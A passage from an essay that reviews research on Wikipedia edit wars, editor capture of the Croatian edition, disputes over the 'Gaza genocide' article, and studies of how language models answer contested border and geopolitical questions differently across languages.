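| Ana and Chloe | 60 and 20 | 20 |
| Dov and Ben | 5 and 45 | 5 |

Without Ana and Ben's pair, the sum is 20 + 5 = 25. An earlier paper, *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia* (2012), counts only editors who have taken part in mutual reverts as E. There are four of them here, so M = 4 × 25 = 100. The 2013 chapter describes E as the total number of editors. If 30 people had edited the village article, M would be 750. Both scores are tiny compared with those of the most disputed real articles. *Edit wars in Wikipedia* (2011) reports that "Anarchism" scored more than 10 million.

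The score works poorly for small articles. If Ana and Ben were the only people fighting, M would be zero even after a thousand reverts, because their pair is left out. An edit war on a page about a remote village is probably most likely to be between two people. An article that one group has controlled from the start can also score as low as an undisputed one, because nobody else was there to revert the group's changes.

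### Which places editors fight over

Yasseri and colleagues scored articles in ten language editions for controversy, as they stood in March 2010, and examined the 100 highest-scoring in each. A quarter were about politics, 17% were about countries, cities and other places, and 15% were about religion. "Croatia" came first in the German edition and "Chile" in the Spanish one. The Arabic top ten included Egypt and Syria, and the Hebrew top ten included the Jewish settlement in Hebron and recent wars in Lebanon and Gaza.

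Most of these disputes were specific to one language. Of the 100 most contested English articles, 67 were not on the German, French or Spanish lists. The researchers also sorted the editions into three groups: English, German, French and Spanish; Czech, Hungarian and Romanian; and Arabic, Persian and Hebrew. Only seven articles appeared in all three groups, those on Israel, Adolf Hitler, the Holocaust, God, atheism, Europe and evolution.

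Maps of the disputes showed that editors in many smaller editions fought mostly over places close to home. The main exception was Israel, where places were among the most disputed in every edition mapped except the Hungarian, Romanian, Japanese and Chinese ones.

A developer who wants a model to take extra care with contested places can't rely on a list of disputes from English Wikipedia. For example, the Romanian city of Lugoj was among the ten most disputed articles on Romanian Wikipedia, but few people outside Romania would think of it as a sensitive subject.

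Disputes also tend to involve politically unstable countries. Yasseri and colleagues cite a 2011 study that scored each country based on how many articles linking to its Wikipedia page had a dispute tag from English editors. These scores correlated at −0.78 with the World Bank's measure of political stability.

Edit wars involve fewer people than their length might suggest. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024), an overview of research on edit wars, reports about 4.7 million reverts in 13 Wikipedia editions between 2001 and 2011. In the network of reverts it describes, a few editors repeatedly undid one another's work, while most clashed only occasionally.

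How edit wars end matters more for a model that learns from the resulting articles. The 2012 paper found that editors often reach agreement in a reasonable time, even on controversial articles, unless new editors keep reopening the dispute. But longer disputes seldom end because one side has the better argument. More often, someone from outside intervenes, the editors become exhausted, or one side clearly outnumbers the other.

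### When opposed editors improve an article

Political disagreement can also make an article better. Shi and colleagues (2017), in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, studied English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They placed each editor on a left–right scale based on how much they had contributed to articles on liberal and conservative subjects. A survey supported this method, finding that editors who mainly worked on liberal subjects identified more with the Democratic Party and those who mainly worked on conservative ones identified more with the Republicans.

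The researchers measured article quality on Wikipedia's own six-step scale, which runs from "stub" to "featured article", and estimated how the mix of editors affected the odds of a higher rating. Articles whose editors came from both ends of the political spectrum had better ratings than articles by like-minded editors or by moderates. The effect was strongest for politics, but it also appeared for social issues and science.

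Contested articles also tend to be long and heavily edited, and articles like that get better ratings whether or not their editors disagree. In Shi and colleagues' three statistical models, a one-unit increase in their measure of length multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 34 to 57. They therefore controlled for length, the number of edits, and the number and experience of editors, and mixed teams still had an advantage. This may be because opposed editors had longer debates on the talk pages and cited Wikipedia's policies more.

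The result is a correlation, and the quality ratings come from Wikipedia's editors. A high rating means that an article is thorough and well sourced by Wikipedia's standards, but the article could still leave out the account of residents if nobody has published it. The two sides in a border dispute may also have less in common than American liberals and conservatives, who largely read the same language and can check the same sources.

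In the same data, the average political position of an article's editors approached 0 as the number of editors grew. An article with thousands of editors will probably attract people from both sides, but one with three editors may not.

### How a few administrators held Croatian Wikipedia

Sometimes one group of editors can force out those who disagree. From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition and gave it a far-right slant. They reverted editors who objected and blocked many of them. In 2021, after those responsible had lost their powers, the Wikimedia Foundation published an assessment that found disinformation there, including Holocaust revisionism.

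*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) examines why nationalists took control of Croatian Wikipedia but not Serbian Wikipedia. The two editions are similar in age and size, their languages are very close, and nationalists had reasons to want control of both. The researchers interviewed members of both communities and people with roles across Wikipedia's editions.

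"Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community" attributes the takeover of Croatian Wikipedia to a combination of three conditions. The edition was a valuable target, it was slow to let new people into positions of authority in its early years, and its members preferred personal relationships to formal rules. An administrator who blocked an opponent could count on friends to support the decision, and the opponent had few formal ways to appeal.

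Serbian editors also disagreed about politics more than Croatian editors did. Kharazian and colleagues discuss this disagreement as a possible protection, though one might expect it to cause more edit wars, and connect it with Shi and colleagues' findings. We can't tell from two cases which of these differences was decisive, but the explanation fits what happened. A faction can't easily block all its opponents if some of them are administrators.

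After the Croatian edition's administrators had blocked their opponents, its articles could have sources, few reverts and no protection notices. They counted as agreed under Wikipedia's rule of presumed consensus, and a model's training text would have contained no sign that the agreement came from blocking people. Meta used the Croatian edition, along with 19 others, to train its first LLaMA model. Its copy dated from 2022, after the administrators had lost control, but volunteers can need years to correct a decade of articles.

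People have attempted something similar on the much larger English edition. In 2008 the pro-Palestinian site *Electronic Intifada* published emails that appeared to come from a campaign by a pro-Israel media group. The emails urged supporters to edit unrelated subjects until they were elected administrators, and then to use their powers against pro-Palestinian editors. Wikipedia banned at least five people for life. In 2024, *Jewish Insider* reported that members of Tech for Palestine, a pro-Palestinian coalition, had used the chat service Discord to coordinate edits, and that they had made about 260 edits to 114 articles.

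### Text that outlasts its author

A topic ban stops an editor from working on a subject but doesn't remove what the editor already wrote. *How Wikipedia Rewrote Zionism* (Zlochin, 2026) describes a sentence that an editor added to the introduction of the English article on Zionism in August 2024, which says that Zionists wanted as much land and as few Palestinian Arabs as possible. The Arbitration Committee later banned that editor from the topic for non-neutral editing, but the sentence is still there. For a year, Wikipedia did not allow editors to discuss changing it.

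The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, found that 91% of one permanently banned editor's changes were still in place, according to The Yeshiva World's *WIKIPEDIA BIAS*. The ADL argues in *Damage Done* that such edits need a systematic review.

That percentage is hard to interpret without a comparison. If 90% of an ordinary editor's changes also survive, the banned editor's text has survived at the usual rate. The committee bans people for their conduct, so a banned editor's sentence isn't necessarily wrong. The sentence about Zionism has 17 citations, some to well-known historians. Zlochin argues that the article misrepresents those historians. A reader could test this by checking the books, but a model that learned the sentence from its training text would not have checked them.

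The ADL and Zlochin both criticize Wikipedia's coverage of Israel. On the other side, Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026) accuses the ADL and its allies of exposing and intimidating editors and of pressuring the Wikimedia Foundation, partly to influence what AI systems learn. If either account is right, the surviving text depends partly on which editors were forced out or frightened away.

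### The first sentence of "Gaza genocide"

An editor created the article now called "Gaza genocide" in December 2023, according to The Signpost. Its first sentence describes the "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" in the Gaza Strip by Israel, and states this as fact without attribution. On October 28, 2025, after a series of disputes, an editor locked the page. Al Jazeera's *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the ‘Gaza genocide’ page?* (2025) initially reported that Jimmy Wales had locked it, but later corrected this.

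Wales objected to the article in a talk-page statement on November 2. In a CNN interview broadcast the next day, Walter Isaacson read him the first sentence, and Wales called the article "one of the worst Wikipedia entries I've seen in a long time". *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) describes the exchange and the uproar among editors that followed. Wales has no more say over an article than any other editor. He gave up his special power to ban people in 2022 and his administrator rights in 2023.

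Wales argued that the claim of genocide was "highly contested", so Wikipedia should not state it in its own voice. He suggested an opening saying that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had either described Israel's actions as genocide or rejected the description. Editors had already discussed the wording at length, but he did not think that settled it. Ynet's *Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales intervenes over ‘Gaza genocide’ page, citing anti-Israel bias* quotes his reminder that neutrality is "non-negotiable" and that editors can't override it by consensus.

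The editors who opposed Wales answered that they had applied the neutrality rule by weighing what scholars, United Nations bodies and human rights groups had concluded, and one told him to "show your homework and argue your position." Wikipedia ranks academic work above the statements of governments, which have political reasons to accept or deny a charge of genocide. In their view, an opening that put the two positions side by side would make experts look more evenly divided than they were.

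More than 40 organisations supported the editors in an open letter in December 2025. NationofChange's *Wikipedia founders face backlash over push to rewrite ‘Gaza genocide’ entry* (2025) reports the organisations' argument that the same "both sides" approach could legitimise denial of the Holocaust or the Armenian genocide. The letter, as published by CAIR (2025), an American Muslim civil rights group that signed it, cites Amnesty International's finding of genocide and a resolution by the International Association of Genocide Scholars.

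The comparison with the Armenian genocide has some force, because Wikipedia states that genocide as fact although only about 30 countries formally recognise it. But historians have had a century to study those events. The war in Gaza is recent, and the International Court of Justice has not yet ruled on South Africa's case accusing Israel of genocide.

Much of the disagreement is about whose objections count. Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors should not state a seriously contested claim as fact. Israel and several other governments reject the charge of genocide, so the claim is plainly contested if their objections count. The case for the current wording is much stronger if only specialists' objections count, because the article reports a growing consensus among scholars of genocide and international law, although some still disagree.

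Wales's sentence doesn't mention scholars, and a reader could not tell from it whether opinion was evenly split or nearly unanimous. The current sentence gives the conclusion that most of the article's expert sources reach, but a person who reads no further would not know that it is a judgment or that Israel denies it.

In late 2026, the article's first sentence still states the genocide as fact. The same paragraph lists who has recognised it, and Israel's denial comes three paragraphs later. Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other cofounder, also posted a statement on the talk page during the dispute. In June 2026, editors banned him indefinitely over a wider campaign about bias on the site. They accused him of "off-wiki canvassing", which means recruiting people elsewhere to influence Wikipedia's discussions. Sanger denies this, according to *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting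 ‘anti-bias initiative’* (Bandler, 2026).

### What a model receives

By the time Wales objected, the discussion of "Gaza genocide" had filled more than 20 archived talk pages. A model's Wikipedia training data usually includes none of this discussion. The Wikimedia Foundation regularly publishes copies of Wikipedia for anyone to download, and developers generally use the one that contains only the current text of each article. The full edit history is a separate and much larger download.

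Developers also clean the text before training, which often removes the padlock symbol on protected pages and the boxes at the top of articles, including those that warn of a dispute over neutrality. Some talk pages may reach a model through a general web crawl, but as separate documents that the model may not connect with the sentence under discussion. A sentence that hundreds of people have argued over therefore looks the same in training as one that a single editor wrote and nobody else read.

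The date of the Wikipedia copy can also determine which account a model learns. In June 2024, Israeli forces freed hostages from the Nuseirat refugee camp in Gaza in a raid that killed many Palestinians. Wikipedia soon had two articles about it. One described a rescue operation and followed the official Israeli account, while the other described a massacre and used figures from the Gaza Health Ministry. Editors fought over both, and in January 2025 they merged them as "Nuseirat rescue and massacre". A copy from autumn 2024 would therefore contain two articles with rival accounts, while one from spring 2025 would contain a single negotiated text.

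An assistant that searches the web has an advantage because it gets a recent version of the article and could also open the public talk page and edit history. A person who read those pages for an hour would learn a good deal about how firm the consensus was. It is unclear whether assistants ever look at them unless a user asks. The citation studies described earlier counted how often assistants cited Wikipedia, but did not report whether the assistants consulted the discussion behind an article.

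There seems to be no published test of whether models' answers follow the wording of a disputed Wikipedia article, though many people assume they do. Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says 'Gaza genocide' page lacked neutrality* (2025) says that chatbots get a large percentage of their information from Wikipedia, and Tech for Palestine's report treats Wikipedia as a route to influencing AI, but neither shows that changing a sentence in an article changed a model's answer. The best indirect evidence is Huang and colleagues' finding on Wikipedia's influence over assistants' answers, but it comes mostly from questions about settled facts.

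Researchers could measure without much difficulty how the opening of the "Gaza genocide" article affects an assistant that retrieves it. They could give a model the article with its present opening, then with the one Wales proposed, and ask the same questions each time. The effect of training on the article is harder to isolate. Researchers could compare models trained before and after editors renamed the article in July 2024, but news coverage and expert opinion were changing in the same period, so a different answer might have nothing to do with Wikipedia.

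Wikipedia's wording on Gaza probably has little effect through training, since a model is also trained on a huge number of news reports, speeches and legal arguments about the war. The wording should matter much more for the village, because the training data may contain little else about it. If Ana outlasts Ben there, her figure could become the model's answer, and the dispute would be too small to appear on any list of edit wars.

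## When Wikipedia's language editions disagree

Ana and Ben fought over the same page. If the village also has an article in the residents' language, other volunteers write it, probably from other newspapers, and they may never hear of the dispute. Their article could give 40 deaths and the English one 12 for years without anyone reverting either figure.

Two editions can differ in three ways. One may omit a fact, as when only the local article names the dead. They may contradict each other, as when one reports 12 deaths and the other 40. Or they may share the facts but frame them differently, so that the army "killed" the villagers in one article and the villagers "died in clashes" in the other. A model that reads both editions can fill in a missing fact. If the death tolls conflict, it has to choose one or report both. Differences in framing are the hardest to catch, because every sentence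 in both articles may be true.

### Three articles about one attack

Hindi is the most widely spoken language in India, and Urdu is the national language of Pakistan. In *Understanding Wikipedia Practices Through Hindi, Urdu, and English Takes*, Hickman, Pasad and colleagues (2024) compared articles about Kashmir as they stood on September 1, 2019. Four weeks earlier, India had revoked Article 370, the part of its constitution that gave Indian-administered Kashmir its autonomy. The Urdu article on Article 370 did not mention the revocation.

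The articles on the Pulwama attack, in which a militant struck a convoy of Indian security forces in February 2019, contradicted one another:

| | English | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security personnel killed | 40 | 45 in one sentence, about 40 in another | 46 |
| Attackers | A local man from Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan | "Pakistani terrorists" | Terrorists; Jaish-e-Mohammed, a separatist group, claimed responsibility |

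Press reports on the first anniversary gave a death toll of 40. Hickman and colleagues think the editions' tolls differed because editors in each language had used different early reports and then made little effort to update them, so the contradiction was probably innocent.

They suspect the framing was more deliberate. The English article included India's accusation against Pakistan and Pakistan's denial. The Hindi article blamed Pakistanis without qualification. The Urdu introduction left out where the attackers came from, but the article called the attack terrorism and named the group, so it wasn't simply a defence of Pakistan.

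The general articles on the Kashmir conflict differed more. According to the Hindi article, Pakistan had attacked India three times and been severely defeated each time. The Urdu article described a dispute between Pakistan, India and Kashmiri freedom fighters over "occupied Kashmir". The researchers could not tell whether the Urdu article gave the freedom fighters too much space, since many Kashmiris write in Urdu and the article's editors may have known more about them.

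The English articles came out best in this comparison, but the researchers judged all three editions by English Wikipedia's neutrality policy. The Urdu edition's own policy page had little more than a definition. The English text also relied on the international press in places. For example, it set aside Pakistan's claim that some captured men were Kashmiri fighters because "international media" had contradicted it. That may well be right, but it again applies the reference-work consensus, which an Urdu-speaking editor might not accept as a neutral standard.

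Differences in size between the editions probably explain much of the rest. On the day India revoked Article 370, people opened the English article about it 2.53 million times, the Hindi article 380,000 times and the Urdu article 382 times. The English article had 120 sources, the Hindi one 11 and the Urdu one 2. On the Pulwama article, the median revert came within half an hour in English and after 77 days in Hindi, though the Hindi figure rests on only 13 reverts. Urdu editors reverted 4 of the 255 edits to their four articles.

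Few people carried corrections from one language edition to another. Of the 137 registered editors who worked on the Hindi articles, 11 had also edited an English one, as had 2 of the 28 who worked on the Urdu articles. All six editors the researchers interviewed said they tried to be neutral, but people who push an agenda are less likely to agree to an interview.

### Which side gets the blame

Kashmir could be an unusual case. In *Collectively biased representations of the past*, Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2019) looked for the same pattern in many conflicts by comparing the articles in the two sides' languages, such as the Spanish and English articles on the Falklands War of 1982.

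In the first study, trained raters read translations of whole articles and coded how each side was portrayed. The articles systematically favoured the side whose language they were in. They presented the opponent as more immoral and more responsible for the conflict, so Argentina looked better in Spanish and the United Kingdom in English.

The second study covered considerably more conflicts but used only the articles' opening sections, and it relied on many participants instead of a few trained raters. The results varied a good deal between conflicts. The bias was stronger for more recent conflicts and when more of an article's top editors belonged to the side in question.

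In a third study, Oeberst and colleagues ruled out two possible explanations: that raters had found articles fairer because they favoured the raters' own country, and that translators had sharpened the wording.

The finding about top editors fits what happened on Croatian Wikipedia, where one faction drove out its opponents. The finding also suggests that widely spoken languages have some protection, since people from Mexico or Spain can edit the Spanish article on the Falklands. A language that only one side speaks has no such outsiders. The village's residents may speak such a language, and the attack is recent, so both conditions that strengthened the bias may apply to their edition.

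However, a disagreement between two articles doesn't show which one is wrong. In some wars one side is more to blame, and the article that blames it more may be the accurate one. A model that took a position halfway between the two would then be less accurate than one that relied only on that article.

### Old battles and shrinking differences

Editions can also grow more alike. *Converging “Truths”?* (2025), a working paper, follows two decades of Wikipedia's accounts of more than 100 historic battles, mainly in 14 large language editions.

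Napoleon's army fought the Austrians near Vienna in 1809. Austrians call the battle Aspern and the French call it Essling, after two different villages. Until 2007, the German Wikipedia article recorded an Austrian victory and the French article a French one, and their figures for French casualties differed by 9,000. The French article now records an Austrian victory with no strategic effect, and both articles give both names. Their casualty figures are 26,500 and 27,000.

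The paper measures such differences in two ways. For numbers, it calculates the gap between the two forces in each edition, then takes the difference between those gaps as the disagreement. French accounts of the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805 put 26,000 French against 18,500 English, a gap of 7,500. English accounts put 30,000 against 17,000, a gap of 13,000, so the disagreement is 5,500. This method can miss a contradiction. If one edition had 30,000 against 20,000 and another had 40,000 against 30,000, the disagreement would be zero.

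For the text, a language model turns each article into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, whatever language they are in. The similarity of two lists *a* and *b* is

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

and the distance between them is 1 minus the similarity. With lists of only two numbers, (3, 1) and (2, 2) have a similarity of 0.89 and a distance of 0.11. The researchers measured each article's distance from a common account, which they defined as the average of the embeddings for more than 50 languages in 2020.

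Articles in the winning side's language appeared earlier, and their first versions averaged about 23,000 bytes, compared with 19,000 for the losing side's language and 12,000 for the languages of countries that had not fought. They were also closer to the common account. The differences shrank over time, in both the numbers and the text. They shrank fastest after editors had linked an article to its counterparts in other languages or added a standard summary box, which lets readers easily compare the result and the casualties.

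The links may not have caused all of the convergence. Editors add them by hand, and someone who finds the French article on a battle may link the German article to it and correct the German text at the same time. The researchers also measured distance from the common account by comparing earlier versions with an average of the 2020 versions, so some of the decrease was inevitable. The casualty figures don't have this problem because the researchers compared them directly between editions.

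### Agreement or accuracy

The articles on Aspern and Essling probably became more accurate as they converged. Historians generally count the battle as a defeat for Napoleon, and the French article no longer describes it as a victory. The casualty figures are harder to judge. Both articles now give figures between the 21,000 in older French sources and the 30,000 in Austrian ones. Editors may have found better research or settled on a number in the middle.

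The common account in *Converging “Truths”?* is an average, and an article can be close to the average without being right. Many of the articles in it may not be independent of each other. *Converging “Truths”?* counted about 56,000 people who had edited articles on 93 conflicts. Only 1,721 of them had worked in more than one language, and three quarters of that group had edited in English. Together with the large share of translations that start from an English article, this suggests that accounts often meet in English Wikipedia and spread from there. If fifty editions took a figure from English, they would not be fifty independent reports of it.

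The same process could remove a correct figure. Suppose the village's article in the local language gives 40 deaths, citing the regional newspaper. Someone links it to the English article, which gives 12 and cites several well-known sources, then changes the local figure to match. The editions now agree, but the residents' figure is gone. To distinguish this from a real improvement, researchers would need to check whether the edit that closed the gap also added better evidence.

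The battles are also more than 175 years old. No government still defends its conduct at Trafalgar, and historians have worked through both sides' archives. Because Oeberst and colleagues found the strongest bias in recent conflicts, the articles on Kashmir may take much longer to converge, if they ever do.

### Facts that only one edition has

Convergence between editions can't help a model with facts that appear only in a small edition. *Information Asymmetry Across Language Varieties* (Pei, Peng et al., 2026) introduces WILOVA-QA, a test of such facts. It pairs Cantonese Wikipedia (146,000 articles) with the Mandarin edition (1.5 million), and Bavarian Wikipedia (27,000) with the German edition (3 million).

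The researchers kept only the pairs in which the smaller edition had the longer article, about one in twenty. Annotators who knew both languages compared the opening sections and wrote 294 questions about facts that appeared only in Cantonese and 178 about facts that appeared only in Bavarian. They wrote the questions in Mandarin or German, as a user from outside the region might.

Six models answered the questions, first closed-book and then with the opening of one or both articles. The table gives the range from the worst model to the best:

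| Text supplied | Cantonese questions answered correctly | Bavarian questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | 8–20% | 12–24% |
| Mandarin or German article | 10–33% | 12–27% |
| Cantonese or Bavarian article | 69–89% | 60–81% |
| Both articles | 65–86% | 57–77% |

The models could therefore read Cantonese and, somewhat less well, Bavarian, but they had not retained the content of the articles in those languages. Adding the Mandarin or German article to the local one lowered every model's score in both languages, by at most 4.5 percentage points.

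One question was about the name of the Hiatamadl, an Alpine folk dance. According to the Bavarian article, the name comes from a song about not liking shepherd girls. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from memory that the name was Viennese dialect for "here we dance". When given the German article, which doesn't explain the name, the model answered that the name meant "hill girl". It answered correctly only when given the Bavarian article. Both wrong answers would sound plausible to someone who doesn't speak Bavarian.

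The six models came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss families, released in 2024 and 2025, and the largest had 120 billion parameters. Current models have probably memorized more. Another language model graded the answers, but the researchers disagreed with only one of the 50 decisions they checked.

A small edition's extra facts can be about subjects outside its own region. Little more than a third of the articles in the test were about the Cantonese- or Bavarian-speaking regions, and some of the Cantonese articles were about Japanese footballers. Many small-edition articles also contain no extra facts. Even among the Bavarian articles longer than their German counterparts, just over half of those the annotators inspected were close to direct translations.

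WILOVA-QA uses the local article as its answer key, so it measures whether a model can find and repeat what local editors wrote. This is usually good enough for a question about the origin of a dance's name. But a model that can accurately repeat a Cantonese article would also repeat the Hindi article on Kashmir, including the sentence about Pakistan's three defeats.

### One territory, several owners

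A model can answer the same question differently in different languages, even when it is given no documents. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, tested this with BorderLines, a set of questions about 251 disputed territories. They asked the model which country each territory belongs to, with the claimants as options. They asked each question in English and in the main language of each country claiming that territory, using 49 languages in all.

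The paper's example is Ceuta, a Spanish city on the African coast that Morocco claims. A model answers "Spain" in English and Spanish but "Morocco" in Arabic. *Consistency* is the percentage of pairs of answers that name the same country. Of the three pairs, only the English and Spanish answers match, so consistency is 33%.

Consistency doesn't show whether answers follow the language of the claimant, so BorderLines has a separate measure of bias:

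bias = 100 × (C − N) / N

C is how often the model names the country in control when asked in that country's language, and N is how often it does so in the other claimants' languages. If the model gives the same answer in every language, C equals N and the bias is zero. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, named the country in control 76.9% of the time in that country's language and 63.2% of the time in the others, a bias of about 22. The language of a question usually mattered little for the news events in *TiEBe*, but for a disputed border, each language has its own published answer.

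The researchers then changed GPT-4's instructions. They told it to answer as a United Nations peacekeeper, as a citizen of the country whose language it was using, or after considering the majority religion and language of the territory and of each claimant:

| Instructions to GPT-4 | Matches the answer key (in English) | Bias | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 79.5% | 21.6 | 70.8 |
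| UN peacekeeper | 80.1% | 10.2 | 72.3 |
| Citizen of a claimant country | 80.1% | 33.8 | 63.7 |
| Consider religion and language | 70.8% | 21.5 | 76.3 |

The peacekeeper instruction halved the bias. But it lowered consistency from 65.6 to 56.3 for the 90 territories that no single country controls, where the dispute is most open. The instruction to consider religion and language produced the most consistent but least accurate answers.

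The answer key comes from the May 2023 version of English Wikipedia's list of territorial disputes. The researchers compared it with the August 2021 version and found that the two differed on who controlled 21 of the 181 territories they had in common. In each case, one version named a country and the other named none. Editors had changed their minds or other editors had taken over, and a model's score would have changed as a result.

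The question "Is Crimea a territory of Russia or Ukraine?" is ambiguous, because it may mean who governs Crimea or who has the legal right to it. GPT-4 answered "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian, but both times it added that Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014 and that most countries did not recognise this. BorderLines counts only the country named, although someone who read the full answers would have learned much the same in both languages.

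### Choosing which documents to read

The next step was to give the models something to read. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, added about 15,000 Wikipedia passages to the BorderLines questions and called the result BordIRlines. For each question, a search system picked the ten passages that seemed most relevant. The researchers varied the languages that it could pick from. GPT-4o's results were as follows:

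| Languages of the passages | Consistency | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 82.7 | 14.3 |
| The language of the question | 76.9 | 12.4 |
| The language of the question and English | 83.2 | 4.2 |
| English only | 90.1 | 10.9 |
| All relevant languages: the question's, English and the other claimants' | 85.2 | 2.4 |
| A different language from the question | 78.7 | 4.7 |

GPT-4o answered less consistently across languages when it was given passages only in the language of the question than when it was given none, because Spanish speakers got the Spanish article and Arabic speakers got the Arabic one. Giving it passages in all the relevant languages made its answers more consistent and nearly removed the bias.

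This held only partly for the other models. All seven models in the study were more consistent when given passages from all the relevant languages than when given passages only in the question's language. Compared with having no passages, four became more consistent and three less. So there is good evidence that an assistant that searches Wikipedia should not search in only one local language, but weaker evidence that searching makes its answers more consistent than answering from memory.

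GPT-4o was most consistent when given only English passages, as expected, because speakers of every language then got answers based on the same edition. But its bias was more than four times as high as with passages in all the relevant languages. A developer who looked only at consistency would choose English and discard the information in the other editions.

When the researchers gave the models passages in a language other than the question's, five of the seven reversed their bias and named the country in control less often in its own language. This is fairly direct evidence that differences between Wikipedia's editions can change a model's answer.

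A search in several languages may also find less variety than it seems to offer. When the question was in English and the system could choose from all the relevant languages, about 94% of the passages it picked were in English. An English speaker who asked about the village would probably never see the article in the residents' language, even if the assistant had searched for it.

### The Spratly Islands

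The Spratly Islands are a group of reefs and small islands in the South China Sea. Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia, Brunei, China and Taiwan each claim some or all of them. Most of the claimants have outposts there, but no country controls the whole group.

When given no documents, GPT-4o named Vietnam as the owner in English, Malay, Tagalog and Vietnamese, and China in both simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan). These six answers form 15 pairs, of which seven agree (six naming Vietnam and one naming China), so consistency is 47%.

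Li, Luo and colleagues then gave the model only English passages, and both Chinese answers changed to Vietnam. If the Vietnamese answer stayed the same, consistency rose to a perfect 100, even though the model now assigned the islands to one of the six claimants in every language.

The passages don't seem to justify the change. GPT-4o, which also labelled them for the study, classed most as neutral or irrelevant, although its viewpoint labels often differed from those of human readers. The model had probably favoured Vietnam from the start, and the English passages may only have weakened whatever had led it to answer "China" in Chinese.

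The result also depended on the form of the answer. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to cite its passages and explain its answer, it again named China in simplified Chinese, although it still had only English passages. One neutral passage came up for every language, but the model interpreted it differently depending on the language of the question. It treated Vietnam's claim as well established when answering the Vietnamese question, and pointed out that China administers the islands from the province of Hainan when answering the Chinese one.

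Without documents, the smallest model in the study, a Llama with 1 billion parameters, had the highest consistency, 93.5. But its English answers matched the answer key 42.9% of the time, slightly less often than random guesses would. It had so little knowledge that changing the language made little difference.

Comparing a model's answers across languages is therefore useful mainly for detecting errors. If the model names different owners, at least one answer is wrong or incomplete. Naming the same owner in every language doesn't show that the answer is right, because the model may have learned a single account from a single source. For example, a model that had learned the army's figure from English Wikipedia would answer "12" in every language. BorderLines and BordIRlines also required models to pick one claimant, so a model could not get credit for the most accurate answer about the Spratlys,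 which is that several countries hold parts of them.

### Newer models

Models newer than GPT-4 and GPT-4o still answer differently in different languages. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) tested GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on the war in Ukraine. The models rated their agreement with ten statements that favour Russia's case and ten that favour Ukraine's. In one pair, the first statement puts substantial responsibility for the war on NATO's expansion, and the second puts it on Russia's expansionist foreign policy. Each model rated every statement ten times in each of 112 languages.

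Chupilkin subtracted the average agreement with the Ukrainian statements from the average agreement with the Russian ones, giving a balance between −100 and 100. A negative balance means the models agreed more with the Ukrainian statements.

| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

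The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, including Russian, but much less in some languages than in others. Countries whose languages produced a stronger lean tended to have given Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies (a correlation of −0.71 across 41 donors). The lean was less closely related to countries' votes at the United Nations (a correlation of 0.38).

Chupilkin suggests that both sides' messages spread through text in many languages and then into training data, but did not trace any particular message. Some of the results may instead reflect models being weak in a language, which could make their ratings less decisive and pull the balance towards zero whatever the language's speakers think. Sango, one of the Central African Republic's two official languages, has very little text online. The country had the most Russia-leaning score of any, −38.3. If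 that is the average for its two official languages, the score for French must have been about −49, close to the average for all countries, so Sango would account for the difference. Weakness in a language can't explain the results for Russian or Mandarin, which the models handle well.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked 17 American, French and Chinese models about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and in English. Fifteen were inconsistent between the two languages, while GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o Mini got full marks in both. Several Western models did worse in Chinese than in English, which the researchers attribute to Chinese-language training text. The correct answer is itself disputed, and a benchmark written in Beijing would score the models differently.

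### The developer's country

All the Chinese models failed the Taiwan benchmark, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored 0 out of 10 in both Chinese and English. Chinese-language text can't be the whole reason, or the model should have done better in English. Alibaba's choices, or the laws it works under, presumably matter too.

*Do language models favor their home countries?*, published in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, is a broader audit. Researchers asked China's DeepSeek, France's Mistral and the American models GPT-4o-mini and Grok to rate six world leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable) on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment.

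DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other three models did, and higher still when the question was in simplified Chinese. It also rated Vladimir Putin higher than the Western models did. But it rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi, and put Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. Among countries and international organisations, it rated Taiwan and Japan highest, which Chinese officials would not have wanted. Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did.

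So a developer's country affects its model, but less strongly and less consistently than national loyalty would. The researchers distinguish two causes. A model picks up views from its training text, much of which is in English even for a Chinese developer, and this could explain DeepSeek's rating of Macron. Developers also add *guardrails*, rules about what a model may say. When DeepSeek rated Xi, its written reasoning repeatedly referred to avoiding sensitive topics such as Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, though its final answers did not mention them.

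These two causes call for different checks. If the bias comes from text in one language, asking again in another language may expose it. But a guardrail can apply in every language, so a user who asks Qwen3 Max the same question in Chinese and English might mistake matching answers for confirmation. Asking a model from another country would be a better check, provided the two models did not learn their answer from the same Wikipedia article.

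## Weighing local testimony against published agreement

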